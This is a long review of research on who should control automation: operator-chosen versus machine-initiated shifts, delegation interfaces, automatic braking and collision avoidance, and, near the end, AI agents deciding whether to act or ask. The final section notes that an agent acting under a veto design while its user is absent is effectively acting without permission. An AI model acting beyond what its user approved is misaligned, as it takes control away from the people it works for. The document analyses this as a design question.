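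In the experiment with a choice before every mission, choosing the fuller explanation was unlikely to improve accuracy, because even students who always had it were no better at telling good advice from bad. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect that the fuller explanation didn't help partly because fixed brief and full explanations alternated unpredictably, which made it harder to learn how to use them. In the other experiment, each setting had its own block of 50 missions. By the last block, the fuller explanation did improve accuracy over the brief one (p = 0.03), and the results with a choice did not differ significantly from either.

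The study therefore gives no evidence that choosing improves accuracy, but it doesn't show that it does harm either. An earlier study that Tatasciore and colleagues cite was more encouraging. People who requested explanations when they needed them were about as accurate as people who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, but they decided faster and trusted the system more. Those who could request explanations asked for the fuller one on 68% of trials, so they may also have had a better idea of when it would help.

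### Why people leave useful help switched off

Some of the reluctance comes from the effort of choosing. Students in the vehicle task rated their workload higher when they had to choose an explanation before every mission (p = 0.02). Pressing the button cannot explain the difference, because they also had to confirm the setting before every mission in the fixed part of the session. When the brief explanation was the default and students could ignore the choice, having the option did not significantly increase their workload. These results fit the idea that a required choice is more tiring than an optional one, although the researchers measured workload differently in the two experiments.

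Declining help can also be reasonable. In one of the Air Force drone experiments that Ruff and Calhoun summarise, participants took longer to plan routes at a high level of automation because they spent time checking the software's imperfect suggestions. An operator who has learned this from experience may do better with less automation.

But people also misjudge what would help them. Tatasciore and colleagues think that students often chose the brief explanation to save mental effort, since the fuller one gave them more to read. Yet when the researchers pooled their experiments on this task, the fuller explanation had on average sped up decisions and lowered rated workload. If students did avoid it to save effort, they were often mistaken. They could tell which missions were hard, but predicting which display would help is more difficult.

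Thropp's students also seem to have overestimated themselves more than they distrusted the machine. They said they generally trusted their own decisions and found the suggestions of a mostly accurate aid reassuring. That would explain why they made so little use of its answers in the visual task, since people who treat advice as reassurance may not change their minds when it disagrees with them.

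A preference for manual control, which Bailey and colleagues suspected in their participants, explains less. Thropp and colleagues did not cut the help off after 10 seconds, as Bailey's experiment did, and their students worked without help for only a minority of the time. Many preferred to answer first and then see the machine's answer, which kept them in charge while still giving them help. An experiment that offers only manual control and a high level of automation could mistake a preference for this middle option for a dislike of automation.

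There is little direct evidence on distrust. In the version of the vehicle task with separate blocks, students trusted the program slightly more when they could ask for the fuller explanation than when they always had the brief one. Their trust did not differ from that of students who always had the fuller explanation, so access to the fuller explanation may have mattered more than being able to choose it.

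Operators can also choose too much automation and leave it on, as many users of the robotic arm did in the experiment by Li and colleagues. This is risky because, in the drone experiments, some participants missed an error by the routing software after a run of reliable suggestions at a high level of automation. Software that was often wrong did less harm at a low level, where people did more of the work themselves. The setting that saves the most effort in a quiet period can be the worst when the software makes a mistake, and an operator who has stopped thinking about the setting won't change it in time.

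### One command for a whole plan

Some designers have tried to reduce the number of decisions an operator has to make by building delegation interfaces, which let her instruct the automation as a supervisor would instruct a subordinate. She can set a goal and leave the details to the software, or specify each step herself. This is a form of adaptable automation because she still starts the change of control. However, one command can start a prepared plan, often called a "play", that would otherwise take many separate settings.

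*Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, 2007) describes a delegation interface for the US Army. The operator picks a template, such as reconnaissance or surveillance, and fills in as many of its details as she likes, and the software completes the rest. In the planned test, one person would direct two ground robots and a helicopter as they searched for roadside bombs ahead of a convoy. A template saves the operator from setting up each vehicle separately.

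Miller and Parasuraman, who developed the theory behind the design, see delegation as a way to keep the flexibility of adaptive automation without its surprises. Freedy and colleagues likewise warn that unpredictable shifts may do more harm than good if the system makes them without the user's approval or knowledge.

In 2005 Parasuraman and others tested the idea in RoboFlag, a game of capture the flag in which one person supervises several robots, and reported that a flexible delegation interface improved performance. Freedy and colleagues, who include Parasuraman, write more cautiously that the experiments "partially validated" the concept in a relatively simple task. They name unbalanced workload and long switching times as possible drawbacks and call for tests in realistic military scenarios.

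A game also makes it easier to prepare suitable plays in advance. The scenario for the Army interface includes blocked roads, lost communications and mechanical failures. When one of these interrupts a play, the operator may have to work out which part of the play has failed and take over the affected vehicle while the others carry on. The play makes the start of a mission easier, but the operator may have to make her most difficult decision when something has already gone wrong.

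The US Air Force developed a similar approach, FLEX-IT (Flexible Levels of Execution-Interface Technologies). A drone operator could fly with a stick and throttle, give the aircraft a short-term path, or start a series of automated tasks with a spoken command. Ruff and Calhoun report that 19 drone operators who saw storyboards and a demonstration found the approach promising, especially the ease of moving between levels of control. In a later evaluation, pilots and gamers used a version for controlling several drones in 90-minute sessions and described their thoughts aloud. They also found it promising but thought it needed to be more flexible and easier to use. Neither study showed whether operators would choose the right level when they were busy.

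A smaller experiment measured more directly how much effort delegating takes. In what the researchers called the "noodle" mode, the operator used the stick and throttle to bend a line on the map, and the drone then followed it. Operators could usually draw a path in less than a minute. The researchers estimated that drawing the path would take 90% less of their attention than flying it by hand.

That estimate compares drawing time with flying time, so it leaves out any attention the operator gives the drone afterwards. Suppose she spends 50 seconds drawing a path that would take 500 seconds to fly by hand. She saves 450 seconds, or 90%. If she also looks at the drone for one second in every five while it flies, she spends another 100 seconds and saves 70%. The saving is still large, but it depends on the path staying suitable for several minutes. If she has to redraw it every minute, she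 loses most of the benefit.

### Whether easier switching is enough

A quicker command helps most when the command itself was the obstacle. Kirlik's operators might have found switching worthwhile if a play or a noodle had replaced the slow set-up of their autopilot. But the space bar in the experiment by Bailey and colleagues took almost no time to press, and having it still raised workload. In the vehicle task, nearly a quarter of the students never asked for the fuller explanation, though one click would have brought it up immediately.

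The operator still has to notice a need and decide what to do about it. Plays can reduce this work during a mission because she can prepare a plan beforehand, at a quieter time, but she must recognise when to start it. Freedy and colleagues included an on-screen assistant that suggests what to do next and alerts the operator to critical problems. The assistant, which she can switch off, takes over some of the noticing and leaves the decision to her. There is some evidence that people work well with such suggestions, including the advantage of suggested over imposed help in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*.

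Operators sometimes also need to control a shift that the machine could easily make by itself. In an Air Force experiment on switching between the cameras of two drones, the display pulled back from one camera's view to a wide view of the area and then zoomed in to the other's. The fully automatic version showed the wide view for two seconds. In the other, the operator could look around and press a button when she was ready to zoom in. Ruff and Calhoun report that the results favoured leaving this step to the operator, though a longer automatic pause might have worked as well. The operator did not have to monitor her own performance separately, because the decision to zoom in came up naturally as she looked for the target. Controls of this kind may avoid much of the extra workload of self-monitoring.

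Better information about when automation is worth using might help more in the other cases than a faster button. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest showing people how difficult each mission is likely to be for them, based on their past performance without help. In Thropp's visual task, such a display could have shown students that they were right about 60% of the time on their own, compared with 90% for the machine.

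## What operators say about control, trust and preference

Operators do not always choose automation well, but designers can still ask them which scheme they want and why. Their answers are good evidence about what key-press logs don't record, such as whether a controller still feels that the work is hers, but weaker evidence about which scheme works best. Researchers also ask several different questions, and the same person can give opposite answers to them.

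| What researchers ask about | A typical question | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived control | Could you decide for yourself how to do the work? | Whether she decided well |
| Trust | Will the system do its part when you cannot check it? | Whether the system deserves her trust |
| Satisfaction | Were you content with the work? | Whether another scheme would have pleased her more |
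| Stated preference | Which of these schemes would you choose? | Whether she would use any of them |
| Willingness to use | Would you switch this on at work? | Whether she would still do so after a year |

A pilot may feel fully in control of an autopilot that she doesn't trust, because she can switch it off. Trust can also change for reasons unrelated to control. In the gearbox experiment, trust in the robot rose over the session across the three groups combined (p = 0.004), which suggests that familiarity mattered. In the Army experiment, forced handoffs hardly changed pilots' answers to the trust questionnaire.

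### A choice that people seldom use

Aviation Today's *How Increasing Levels of Automation Impact Air Traffic Controllers* (2022) reports what Michèle Rieth, who studies automation in air traffic control, learned from controllers through interviews, workshops and an online survey. Controllers need to feel good at their job, in control of decisions about it and connected to other people. Automation saves them coordination work and improves safety, but they spend more time watching a system and less time directing aircraft. They were still satisfied, though they felt that meaningful parts of the job were disappearing. Rieth said that controllers are more likely to lose their sense of autonomy and competence when automation moves from providing information to making decisions.

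Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann (2024) then tested whether a choice of automation would prevent that loss. They ran the same online experiment once with 93 novices and once with 126 air traffic controllers. Everyone did two tasks at once. One group had automation that only provided information, another had automation that made decisions, and a third could switch between the two.

The results were similar in both studies. People who could switch rarely did so, but having the choice could increase their sense of autonomy. They were highly satisfied and saw their role more positively, and Rieth and colleagues found no negative effect on performance or workload. The agreement between the two samples matters because most experiments in this field have tested only students, whose idea of a good job may differ from a controller's.

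An option can matter to people even if they seldom use it, because someone who could have changed a setting and didn't has, in a sense, chosen it. In the gearbox experiment, having speed buttons made people feel more autonomy, though they changed the speed only about once on average.

The finding on workload seems to conflict with the experiment by Bailey and colleagues, in which having control of the automation added 13 points. The reported test implies a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations. If Rieth's three groups were equal in size, each had 42 controllers in the second study, enough to detect a difference that large about 97% of the time. The study would probably have missed a difference half as large. The choices also differed, because Rieth's participants had some automation even if they ignored the switch, whereas Bailey's students lost their automation after 10 seconds.

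Neither of Rieth's studies had an adaptive group. They are evidence that people feel better when they can change a setting than when nobody can, but they don't show how people would have felt if the system had changed it for them. In the gearbox experiment, which had an adaptive group, reported autonomy was not significantly lower when the robot adjusted its own speed than when people used the buttons.

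### What professionals want to keep for themselves

The airline pilots surveyed about automation wanted to give their consent in most situations, but not all. In one questionnaire, air traffic controllers expected automation to make their work safer as long as it worked as intended. They also feared that they would lose their skills and their awareness of the traffic, and would then have to take over when the automation failed. A controller with both beliefs could reasonably favour automation and still want to do some of the work by hand.

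In one study, 25 experienced assembly workers preferred sharing tasks flexibly with a robot to having a fixed division. They were more willing to give the robot manual tasks than tasks that required thought. This matches Rieth's observation about decisions and suggests that workers can hand over a good deal of labour without feeling they have lost control.

Designers can use such distinctions to limit what an adaptive system may do. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* describes a digital assistant with three modes. In the first, it monitors the traffic and informs the controller. In the second, it recommends an action and waits for her to confirm it. In the third, it starts the action, notifies her and lets her veto it. Its rules allow it to perform only supporting functions, and its display always shows who has each task.

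The researchers held workshops with expert controllers to find out when such an assistant would be acceptable. They discussed which tasks it could take, when control should change hands, how much warning controllers should get before a change and how much explanation they needed. These questions are more useful than asking whether controllers want to be in charge, because almost any professional would say yes. But the experts were predicting how they would react, and a warning that seems long enough in a workshop may be too short during a busy shift.

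### When an AI teammate changes its own autonomy

People may judge a machine differently if they think of it as a colleague. *Adapt and Overcome* reports a survey of 103 people about an AI teammate that could change how independently it worked. The researchers gave them ten short descriptions of situations in incident response (dealing with a disruption or an emergency) and asked about the teammate's level of autonomy. They then interviewed 22 of the respondents about how such an AI would affect the team's performance and cohesion.

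Respondents' judgements depended on how formal and predictable the work was. The researchers conclude that designers can use a team's work cycle to assign levels of autonomy. When a phase has set procedures, designers can decide beforehand how much the AI may do and let it change its own level of autonomy automatically. When the team has to work out what to do, people need to supervise the AI more closely. By this reasoning, an AI could collect routine reports alone but should consult the team about a fault nobody has seen before.

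This rule can conflict with the pilots' survey, in which pilots accepted more independent automation when they were short of time and overloaded. An unfamiliar emergency leaves people little time and is also hard to predict, so the pilots' answers support letting the machine act, while the AI survey's results support closer supervision. Rouse's argument for machine-initiated help is also strongest in such an emergency. A designer who asks people only about time pressure, or only about predictability, will miss the conflict.

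With ten descriptions, the survey could vary the situation systematically, and its 103 participants could give up to 1,030 judgements, but those judgements are about an imagined colleague. Nobody in the survey had a task taken away halfway through, or discovered too late that the AI had stopped doing its part of the work. The interviews can explain why people set the limits they did, but not whether they would keep to them after working with the system.

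In a related experiment on AI teammates, participants judged an AI agent more trustworthy and more competent when it explained itself less, the opposite of what designers usually expect. An AI that explains little may give people fewer reasons to doubt it. If so, a high trust rating doesn't show that they understand what it is doing.

### The case for the operator's authority

The main theoretical case for operator control predates most of this evidence. In *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) set out the theory behind delegation interfaces. People can seldom delegate to machines as flexibly as they delegate to each other. Miller and Parasuraman argue that this flexibility would improve situation awareness and overall performance, balance workload, and lead operators to use automation more accurately and accept it more readily.

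Delegation of this kind requires the person and the machine to break the work into tasks in the same way. Miller and Parasuraman therefore propose a shared model in which large tasks contain smaller ones, so that an operator can delegate at any level. They built a prototype, modelled on a sports team's playbook, for planning drone missions. By design, the machine may decide a great deal, but only within a task the operator has given it.

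Gloria Calhoun moved towards this position over a decade. Kidwell and colleagues, including Calhoun, concluded from their 2012 drone experiment that a system that automatically rebalanced workload might be more effective than one that left the job to the operator. By 2022 she was arguing that human authority should come first. According to *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*, she is concerned about transparency, trust and accountability. If operators find automatic changes unpredictable or unreasonable, they may lose awareness of the situation or stop accepting the system. Calhoun also thinks researchers have spent too much effort perfecting adaptive systems, and wants them to test "adaptable automation enabled with efficient interface design".

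The 2012 experiment can support both of Calhoun's positions, depending on whether a designer cares more about the extra workload of adaptable control or its benefits for confidence and change detection. Calhoun's emphasis on the interface addresses the workload problem, since she expects a better interface to reduce the effort of choosing.

Research on work and motivation offers another argument for giving operators control. Psychologists have long treated autonomy as a basic need, and one influential model holds that high demands cause strain mainly when people have little control over their work. Berretta and colleagues suggest that in monotonous assembly work, the extra thought that goes into managing a robot could even be welcome. If so, a higher workload score is not always worse, though this would not apply to a pilot who is already at her limit.

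### When a preference is a poor guide

One objection to all this is that people can want control and still use it badly. An operator who has to ask for help relies on her own sense of how busy she is, so if she notices too late that she is falling behind, she asks too late. She may also think the session went well, because she never saw how much better it would have gone with earlier help, and so prefer the scheme that worked less well for her.

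Such comparisons are unfair to adaptive systems because an operator notices a shift that interrupts her for no good reason, but has nothing to remember when a well-timed shift prevents a mistake. She could therefore form a low opinion of a system that helped more often than it hindered.

The driving experiment partly fits this account. Drivers kept their lane better in curves when the car changed its steering, but 13 of the 24 said they would rather make the changes themselves. That is barely a majority, and those 13 may not have been the drivers who did worse when they made the changes themselves. In Tatasciore and colleagues' vehicle task, students often passed up explanations that on average made their decisions faster and easier. This is clearer evidence that people misjudge what will reduce their workload, though it concerns information rather than the division of work.

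But the objection also weakens part of the evidence against operator control. Much of the evidence that choosing is a burden comes from questionnaires in which people rate their own workload. If we dismiss a driver's preference because she cannot judge her effort, we should be equally wary of the 13 points in the experiment by Bailey and colleagues. The worse fuel scores in that experiment don't have this weakness, because the software recorded them.

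A machine would not necessarily judge better than the operator. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, points out that a measured change in an operator's condition does not establish what the change means psychologically, what it will lead to or whether automation should intervene. An operator's heart may race because she is overloaded, or because she has just spotted a problem and is handling it well. Vogl proposes that a system should meet a separate standard of evidence at each step from measurement to inference to forecast, with a defined limit on what it may then do.

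In other cases, people prefer the arrangement that works better. Baraglia's participants mostly favoured the robot that helped without being asked, and they finished sooner with it than when they had to ask for help. In another experiment, where people shared a workspace with an AI agent, teams performed best when the agent adjusted its own autonomy to the situation, and people rated that agent the most intelligent. This rating doesn't measure preference, but it shows that a system can take the initiative and still make a good impression.

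Rieth and colleagues found that satisfaction and performance were correlated. A correlation between individuals doesn't show that the scheme with the most satisfied users is the one that makes them perform best, because people who are good at a task tend to enjoy it more under any scheme.

People may also ask for control because the automation doesn't suit them. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* cites an experiment by Wilson and Russell in which automation tailored to the individual operator had more potential benefit than automation based on group averages. A trigger set for the average person will shift control too early or too late for many operators, who will want to make the shifts themselves. Tailoring the trigger to each operator might satisfy them as well as giving them a switch would. The same source cites an experiment by Calhoun and others in which pilots could move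 between four ways of controlling drones, from manual flying to plays. The pilots also wanted to combine several of these within a single task. That would let them match the automation more closely to the situation, but would give them more to decide.

Accountability is the argument for operator authority that depends least on how well operators judge their own workload. A pilot who must answer for a flight has a claim to decide how it is flown, even if she judges her workload poorly. That claim has to be weighed against safety, and pilots' liking for control does not strengthen it. Experiments can, however, disprove the predictions about performance and accurate use. Operators of the robotic arm, for example, could freely choose the level of automation and often chose too much.

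Even a mistaken preference can affect safety if it makes people stop using a system. Suppose an adaptive aid prevents 15 errors in every 100 while it is on, and an adaptable aid that operators never turn off prevents 12. If operators dislike the adaptive aid and disable it more than a fifth of the time, it prevents fewer errors than the adaptable one. Designers comparing the two need to know how often people will switch each one off, and records from months of real work are much better evidence of that than a preference stated after an hour in a laboratory.

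## Machines that take control when time is short

An operator's preference for starting changes of control herself matters less when she has no time to do so. A design that asks for her consent works only if she can notice the request, decide and answer while the machine can still prevent the harm. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) compares how much time different warnings leave the operator.

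| Warning | Time before a possible collision |
|---|---|
| Airliner close to terrain, first caution | About 40 to 60 seconds |
| Airliner close to terrain, urgent warning | About 20 to 30 seconds |
| Airliner close to another aircraft, instruction to climb or descend | 15 to 35 seconds |
| Car about to hit something | A few seconds |

Pilots are supposed to respond within 5 seconds to an instruction to climb or descend, so an airliner crew usually has time to answer when the automation asks for consent. Drivers often don't have time, and they have far less training. Asking for consent is also of little use for a simple action such as braking, because a driver can press the brake about as quickly as a button marked "yes".

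### How long a car can wait for its driver

In *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005) measured how quickly 20 students braked in a driving simulator. Adaptive cruise control kept their car at a set distance from the one in front, but it could not brake hard enough when that car slowed sharply. Without an alert, the students took 1.62 seconds on average to start braking. After several trials with correct alerts, they took 1.29 seconds. When the alert then failed to sound, they took 2.63 seconds, about a second longer than when they had no alert to rely on.

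Ten of the students had no alert in the next trial either, and they braked after 1.73 seconds, so the failure had made them more watchful. But ratings of the alerts soon recovered. Inagaki and colleagues conclude that drivers may not stay vigilant for long after a failure, and that cars need a technical backup.

The experiment tested three designs on simulated drivers, with 5,000 runs for each combination of settings. The driver followed another car, both at 100 km/h, until the car in front braked at 0.4 *g* (0.4 times the acceleration due to gravity). An attentive driver responded to the alert after about 1.5 seconds. One who trusted the cruise control completely took about 3 seconds or panicked, and an inactive one never responded. The table shows the results when one in ten earlier slowdowns had alarmed the driver and ten uneventful ones in a row lowered the driver's vigilance by one step.

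| What the car does | Collisions with an 80-metre gap | Collisions with a 50-metre gap |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts the driver | 1,300 | 1,478 |
| Alerts her, and brakes if she hasn't after 2 seconds | 0 | 1,280 |
| Alerts her and brakes at once | 0 | 0 |

The jump from 0 to 1,280 collisions depends on about a tenth of a second of waiting time, so it is weaker evidence against giving the driver time to respond than it looks. The speeds and braking rates in the simulation imply that the car can wait about 5 seconds at 80 metres and 1.9 seconds at 50 metres before its own braking comes too late. The 1,280 collisions match the number of simulated drivers who never braked. A wait of 1.8 seconds would have prevented all the collisions and still left attentive drivers time to brake first.

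Inagaki and colleagues doubt that a shorter wait would solve the problem, because one second may not be long enough for a person to hear an alert, understand it and act. The braking times they measured support this doubt. By the same calculation, at gaps below about 43 metres the car must start braking within 1.29 seconds, the average time students needed even with reliable alerts. At those gaps, a veto design gives most drivers no real chance to respond first. Below about 27 metres, even immediate braking is too late.

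Immediate braking has no drawback in this simulation because every emergency is genuine. The simulation does not show whether automatic braking makes drivers less vigilant. If it does, a car that waits 2 seconds could be worse than one that only sounds an alert. Alerts alone resulted in just 19 collisions at 50 metres when the driver's vigilance fell only after 20 uneventful slowdowns.

### Warning the driver or acting for her

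In *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, Inagaki and Itoh (2006) used real drivers to compare warnings with automatic action. Ten students, eight men and two women, drove a moving simulator at about 80 km/h on a motorway with lane closures. They also did a simple sum every three seconds, to weaken their awareness of the traffic.

In one scenario, the driver's own lane was closed ahead, and a faster car was in her blind spot when she wanted to move over. In another, the overtaking lane was closed, and a fast car cut in front of her and braked sharply. The system gave a spoken warning on some drives and acted on others, either countering her steering to keep the car in its lane or braking. Each driver met each danger twice with each kind of support, giving 20 encounters for each combination of danger and support.

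| Scenario | Collisions without support | Collisions with a warning | Collisions with automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Another car cutting in | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Warnings and automatic steering both significantly reduced collisions when drivers changed lanes, but only automatic braking did so when another car cut in. The reported statistics imply that the tests treated each driver's two encounters as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Everyone also drove without support first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Practice is less likely to explain the differences between warning and acting, because half of the drivers had warnings before automatic action and half had them after. Those differences are too small, however, to show which prevents more collisions.

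Drivers rated automatic steering about as effective as the warning but accepted it less (p = 0.018). They accepted automatic braking as readily as a warning. These results fit Inagaki and Sheridan's conjecture that drivers mainly resist a machine that blocks their own actions.

Acceptance may also depend on whether the driver can see the hazard. She can see the car that has cut in front of her, so the braking makes sense. If she hasn't seen the car in her blind spot, the steering wheel seems to resist her for no reason. *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) found that people accepted system-initiated control as long as it could not surprise them. Displaying the hidden car might therefore make the steering intervention more acceptable without weakening it.

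As another remedy, Inagaki and Itoh suggest making the steering wheel slightly heavier but letting the driver overpower it. They call this "soft protection", as opposed to "hard protection", which the driver cannot override. But another simulator experiment, reported in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008), found that warnings sometimes failed and that drivers' mistaken reasoning could make soft protection less effective. For example, a driver who sees nothing in the mirror might conclude that the heavy steering is a fault and push through it.

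Itoh and colleagues found that people's trust in automation declined when they disagreed with it, even if it was correct. When the automation acted without letting people intervene, trust held up if the automation was completely reliable but tended to fall if it was highly but not perfectly reliable. No real emergency system is perfect, so designers should expect some loss of trust even in a system that does far more good than harm.

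### Automation that responds to where the driver looks

A system can also act before an emergency, when the driver stops watching the road. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, tracked the eyes of 31 people in a desktop driving simulator. The car kept to 70 km/h, and six times per drive participants had to change a CD beside them when they heard a beep.

In the "backup" condition, participants steered by hand until they had looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds. The automation then steered until they had looked back for about 4.5 seconds. In the "forced" condition, the automation steered and handed control to them when they looked away. Cabrall and colleagues note that many cars with partial automation also return control to a driver who isn't paying attention. The figures below are medians, except for the share of time and the preferences.

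| Measure | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time with automatic steering | 0% | 22% | 76% |
| Average distance from lane centre while steering by hand | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |
| Score for changing the CDs (0 to 10) | 8.50 | 9.00 | 8.67 |
| People who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

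Backup was significantly better than both alternatives on steering, workload and CD changing. The timing of the help mattered more than its amount. In the forced condition, the automation steered for three-quarters of the drive, yet people reported as much workload as with no automation.

Some of the trouble in the forced condition came from the handover itself. The only warning was a dashboard bar that turned yellow 0.75 seconds beforehand, when the driver was already looking elsewhere. The steering wheel was also disconnected during automatic steering, so the car could jerk sideways if the wheel wasn't straight when she took over. A better handover would probably have reduced the errors, though she would still have had to steer while changing a CD.

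Inagaki and colleagues describe a similar experience that Inagaki had on a Tokyo expressway. He was gripping the wheel to imitate a tense driver, and the lane-keeping system classified him as inactive. It announced that it would return the steering to him, but he missed the message. At the next bend, the car went straight and crossed the lane boundary.

Even with the backup, some drivers left the lane. The lane was 5 metres wide, so a 2-metre-wide car crosses the edge when it is more than 1.5 metres off centre. The median driver's largest error was 1.67 metres. This may be partly because the car travels 29 metres in the 1.5 seconds before the automation responds.

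Cabrall and colleagues had no condition in which drivers switched the automation on themselves, though three participants said they would have preferred to change control manually. Such a condition would have been a fair comparison, because a driver can foresee changing a CD, unlike a car braking ahead, and can press a button before she looks away. The experiment therefore supports automatic backup over no backup, but it isn't evidence that the machine has to start the change of control.

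Triggers that depend on what the driver is thinking about are much slower than a gaze trigger. In *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support*, Itoh describes attempts to detect when drivers were doing mental arithmetic. Detection based on the pulse in one participant's ear took more than 30 seconds in about half of the trials. Itoh's framework therefore uses this kind of monitoring for earlier support, such as drawing the driver's attention to the traffic. In an emergency, the main sign of inattention is that the driver has not yet braked.

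### Avoiding the ground and avoiding the car in front

The automatic ground collision avoidance system for combat aircraft relies on a similar sign. As Inagaki describes it, the computer gives a "pull-up" warning when it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground. If the pilot pulls up aggressively, the computer does nothing more, but if she doesn't respond, it takes control and flies the avoidance manoeuvre.

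The computer can make only one kind of manoeuvre, in a situation that its designers can define in advance. The pilot also has an unusual kind of veto, keeping control by making the manoeuvre that the computer would otherwise make. The computer therefore cannot distinguish a pilot who rightly ignores a false warning from one who is unconscious, so its prediction of danger has to be accurate, and it has to wait until a pilot who knew about the danger would almost certainly have acted.

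Airliners' terrain warnings leave the manoeuvre to the crew. In 1995 a Boeing 757 flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, although the pilot responded to the warning at once by pulling up and applying maximum thrust. He had forgotten to retract the speed brakes, panels that slow the aircraft. Inagaki argues that an automatic mechanism to retract them could have prevented the crash. Machine-initiated action is easy to justify here, because hardly any pilot would want full thrust and speed brakes together, and retracting the brakes would help the climb the pilot had already started.

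Automatic emergency braking in cars also works in steps. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) describes a system that tightens the seat belt and warns the driver, then brakes if she is late to respond. At that time, Japanese cars used the system only to make collisions less severe, not to avoid them. Regulators feared that drivers would stop paying attention if the car took every safety action for them.

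Inagaki doubts that drivers would rely on emergency braking in this way, because they rarely see it work and it lasts only a few seconds, which gives them no time for anything else. But a driver who trusts the brakes to catch her mistakes can watch the road less throughout the journey and, for instance, read messages. In the experiment by Cabrall and colleagues, people looked away from the road more when they had the backup. That automation came on at every distraction and never failed, so people had more reason to rely on it than they would on emergency braking.

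The guidelines of Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project require that drivers be able to override an assistance system. Cruise control gives them time to do so. With emergency braking, they would have to notice the braking, decide it was wrong and counteract it within a few seconds, which Inagaki considers unrealistic. In practice, therefore, the system's power is limited by how late and how briefly it brakes.

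Judging such systems by accident records usually means comparing crashes with and without them. Emergency braking includes a warning, so a fall in crashes combines the effects of both. In Inagaki and Itoh's cut-in scenario, automatic braking reduced the collisions from seven to none, but a warning alone reduced them to two. Someone who compared only cars with and without automatic braking would attribute all seven prevented collisions to the machine taking control, when a warning alone might have prevented five of them.

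A count of aircraft saved also overstates the benefit of automatic recovery, because it includes an unknown number of pilots who were slow to respond but would still have pulled up in time. To learn whether the machine needed to start the manoeuvre, researchers would have to compare it with a version in which the pilot hears the same warning and can order the same automatic recovery with one button. That version would not help an unconscious pilot, but it might work as well for a distracted one. Researchers would also need to record unnecessary interventions, because a system that acts earlier will tend to prevent more accidents but cause more false alarms.

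### When the machine overrides someone who was right

Suppose a driver swerves to avoid a child whom the car has not detected, and the car steers her back because another vehicle is in the next lane. She then lacks the control that the Convention on Road Traffic requires her to have. Inagaki acknowledges that machine-initiated control is not fully compatible with the convention, but argues that it is still sometimes appropriate because human abilities are limited.

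With hard protection, it would be unreasonable to blame the driver for an outcome she tried to prevent but could not. Responsibility falls more naturally on the people who decided when the car may intervene, such as its manufacturer and the regulator who approved it. Soft protection seems to return responsibility to the driver, but Inagaki and Sheridan's warning against blaming people who had almost no time to respond applies here too.

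Letting drivers override the machine can also do harm. Suppose the machine intervenes 1,000 times, 950 of them rightly and 50 wrongly. If drivers override four-fifths of the wrong interventions and a tenth of the right ones, they correct 40 mistakes and undo 95 rescues. Soft protection, which drivers can override, is then safer than hard protection, which they can't, only if a wrong intervention does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a rescue prevents. A manufacturer that chooses hard protection for this reason may save lives overall, but it also accepts that some drivers who were right will be unable to act, and it has a strong obligation to answer to them.

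Inagaki suggests that a machine may take life-saving action without an order if the operator approved such actions beforehand. This makes sense for a fighter pilot who has trained with the system and knows when it will act. It is less convincing for ordinary drivers, who usually don't read the manuals thoroughly. Inagaki and colleagues deliberately copied this habit before their expressway tests. Approving a rescue beforehand also doesn't mean accepting blame for the machine's mistakes.

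Sometimes a person cannot tell whether her action is correct. In 2002 two airliners collided over southern Germany when both descended, although their collision-avoidance systems had told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The systems had coordinated their instructions, so whether descending was safe depended on what the other crew did. A pilot who overrides such an instruction also puts the people in the other aircraft at risk.

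## AI agents that must decide whether to act or ask

An AI agent here is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as editing code, booking travel or running commands on a computer. Unlike emergency braking, where the goal is obvious but time is short, an agent's task often leaves time to ask but has an unclear goal. The agent can go ahead, ask what the user meant, request approval, or wait until the user calls on it. Waiting resembles adaptable automation, requesting approval is a consent design, and going ahead while the user can interrupt is an override design.

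The parallel with cockpits partly holds. A programmer may be busy with other work while her agent runs, so a question interrupts her and an unannounced change can surprise her. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that she has to both pursue her own goal with the agent and oversee it. An operator who has to fly and also judge when she needs help has a similar double job.

The parallel fails where the goal is open-ended. Someone who tells an agent to delete "the old files" may not have decided which files she means. It also fails when the user is absent, since a user may start a job and go to a meeting, while a pilot stays in the cockpit. A request for consent then stops the work until she comes back, and a veto design amounts to acting without permission because nobody is there to object. On the other hand, most coding decisions can wait an hour for an answer, unlike decisions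 in an aircraft near the ground.

### Help that arrives unasked

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, compared a programming assistant that waited for questions with one that also volunteered suggestions. Each of 65 students programmed for 20 minutes with the waiting assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions. They added features to an existing program, such as an online store, or worked with unfamiliar software packages. The proactive assistant made suggestions after the student had been idle for 5 seconds, but at most once every 20 seconds. It also responded immediately when the student's program produced an error.

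| Proactive version | Gain in tests passed over the waiting assistant | Students who preferred it to the waiting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only | 18.0% | 90% |
| Suggestions with a preview of the changed code | 12.1% | 80% |
| More frequent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

All three gains were statistically significant, but they may come from the proactive assistants' access to the student's code rather than from their initiative. The waiting assistant could not see the code, and some students complained about this. The proactive versions could all see it, so comparing them with each other avoids this problem. The version with more frequent suggestions waited 5 seconds between them instead of 20, showed five at a time instead of three, and lacked some guiding prompts. Students called it distracting and annoying, but they still passed more tests with it than with the waiting assistant.

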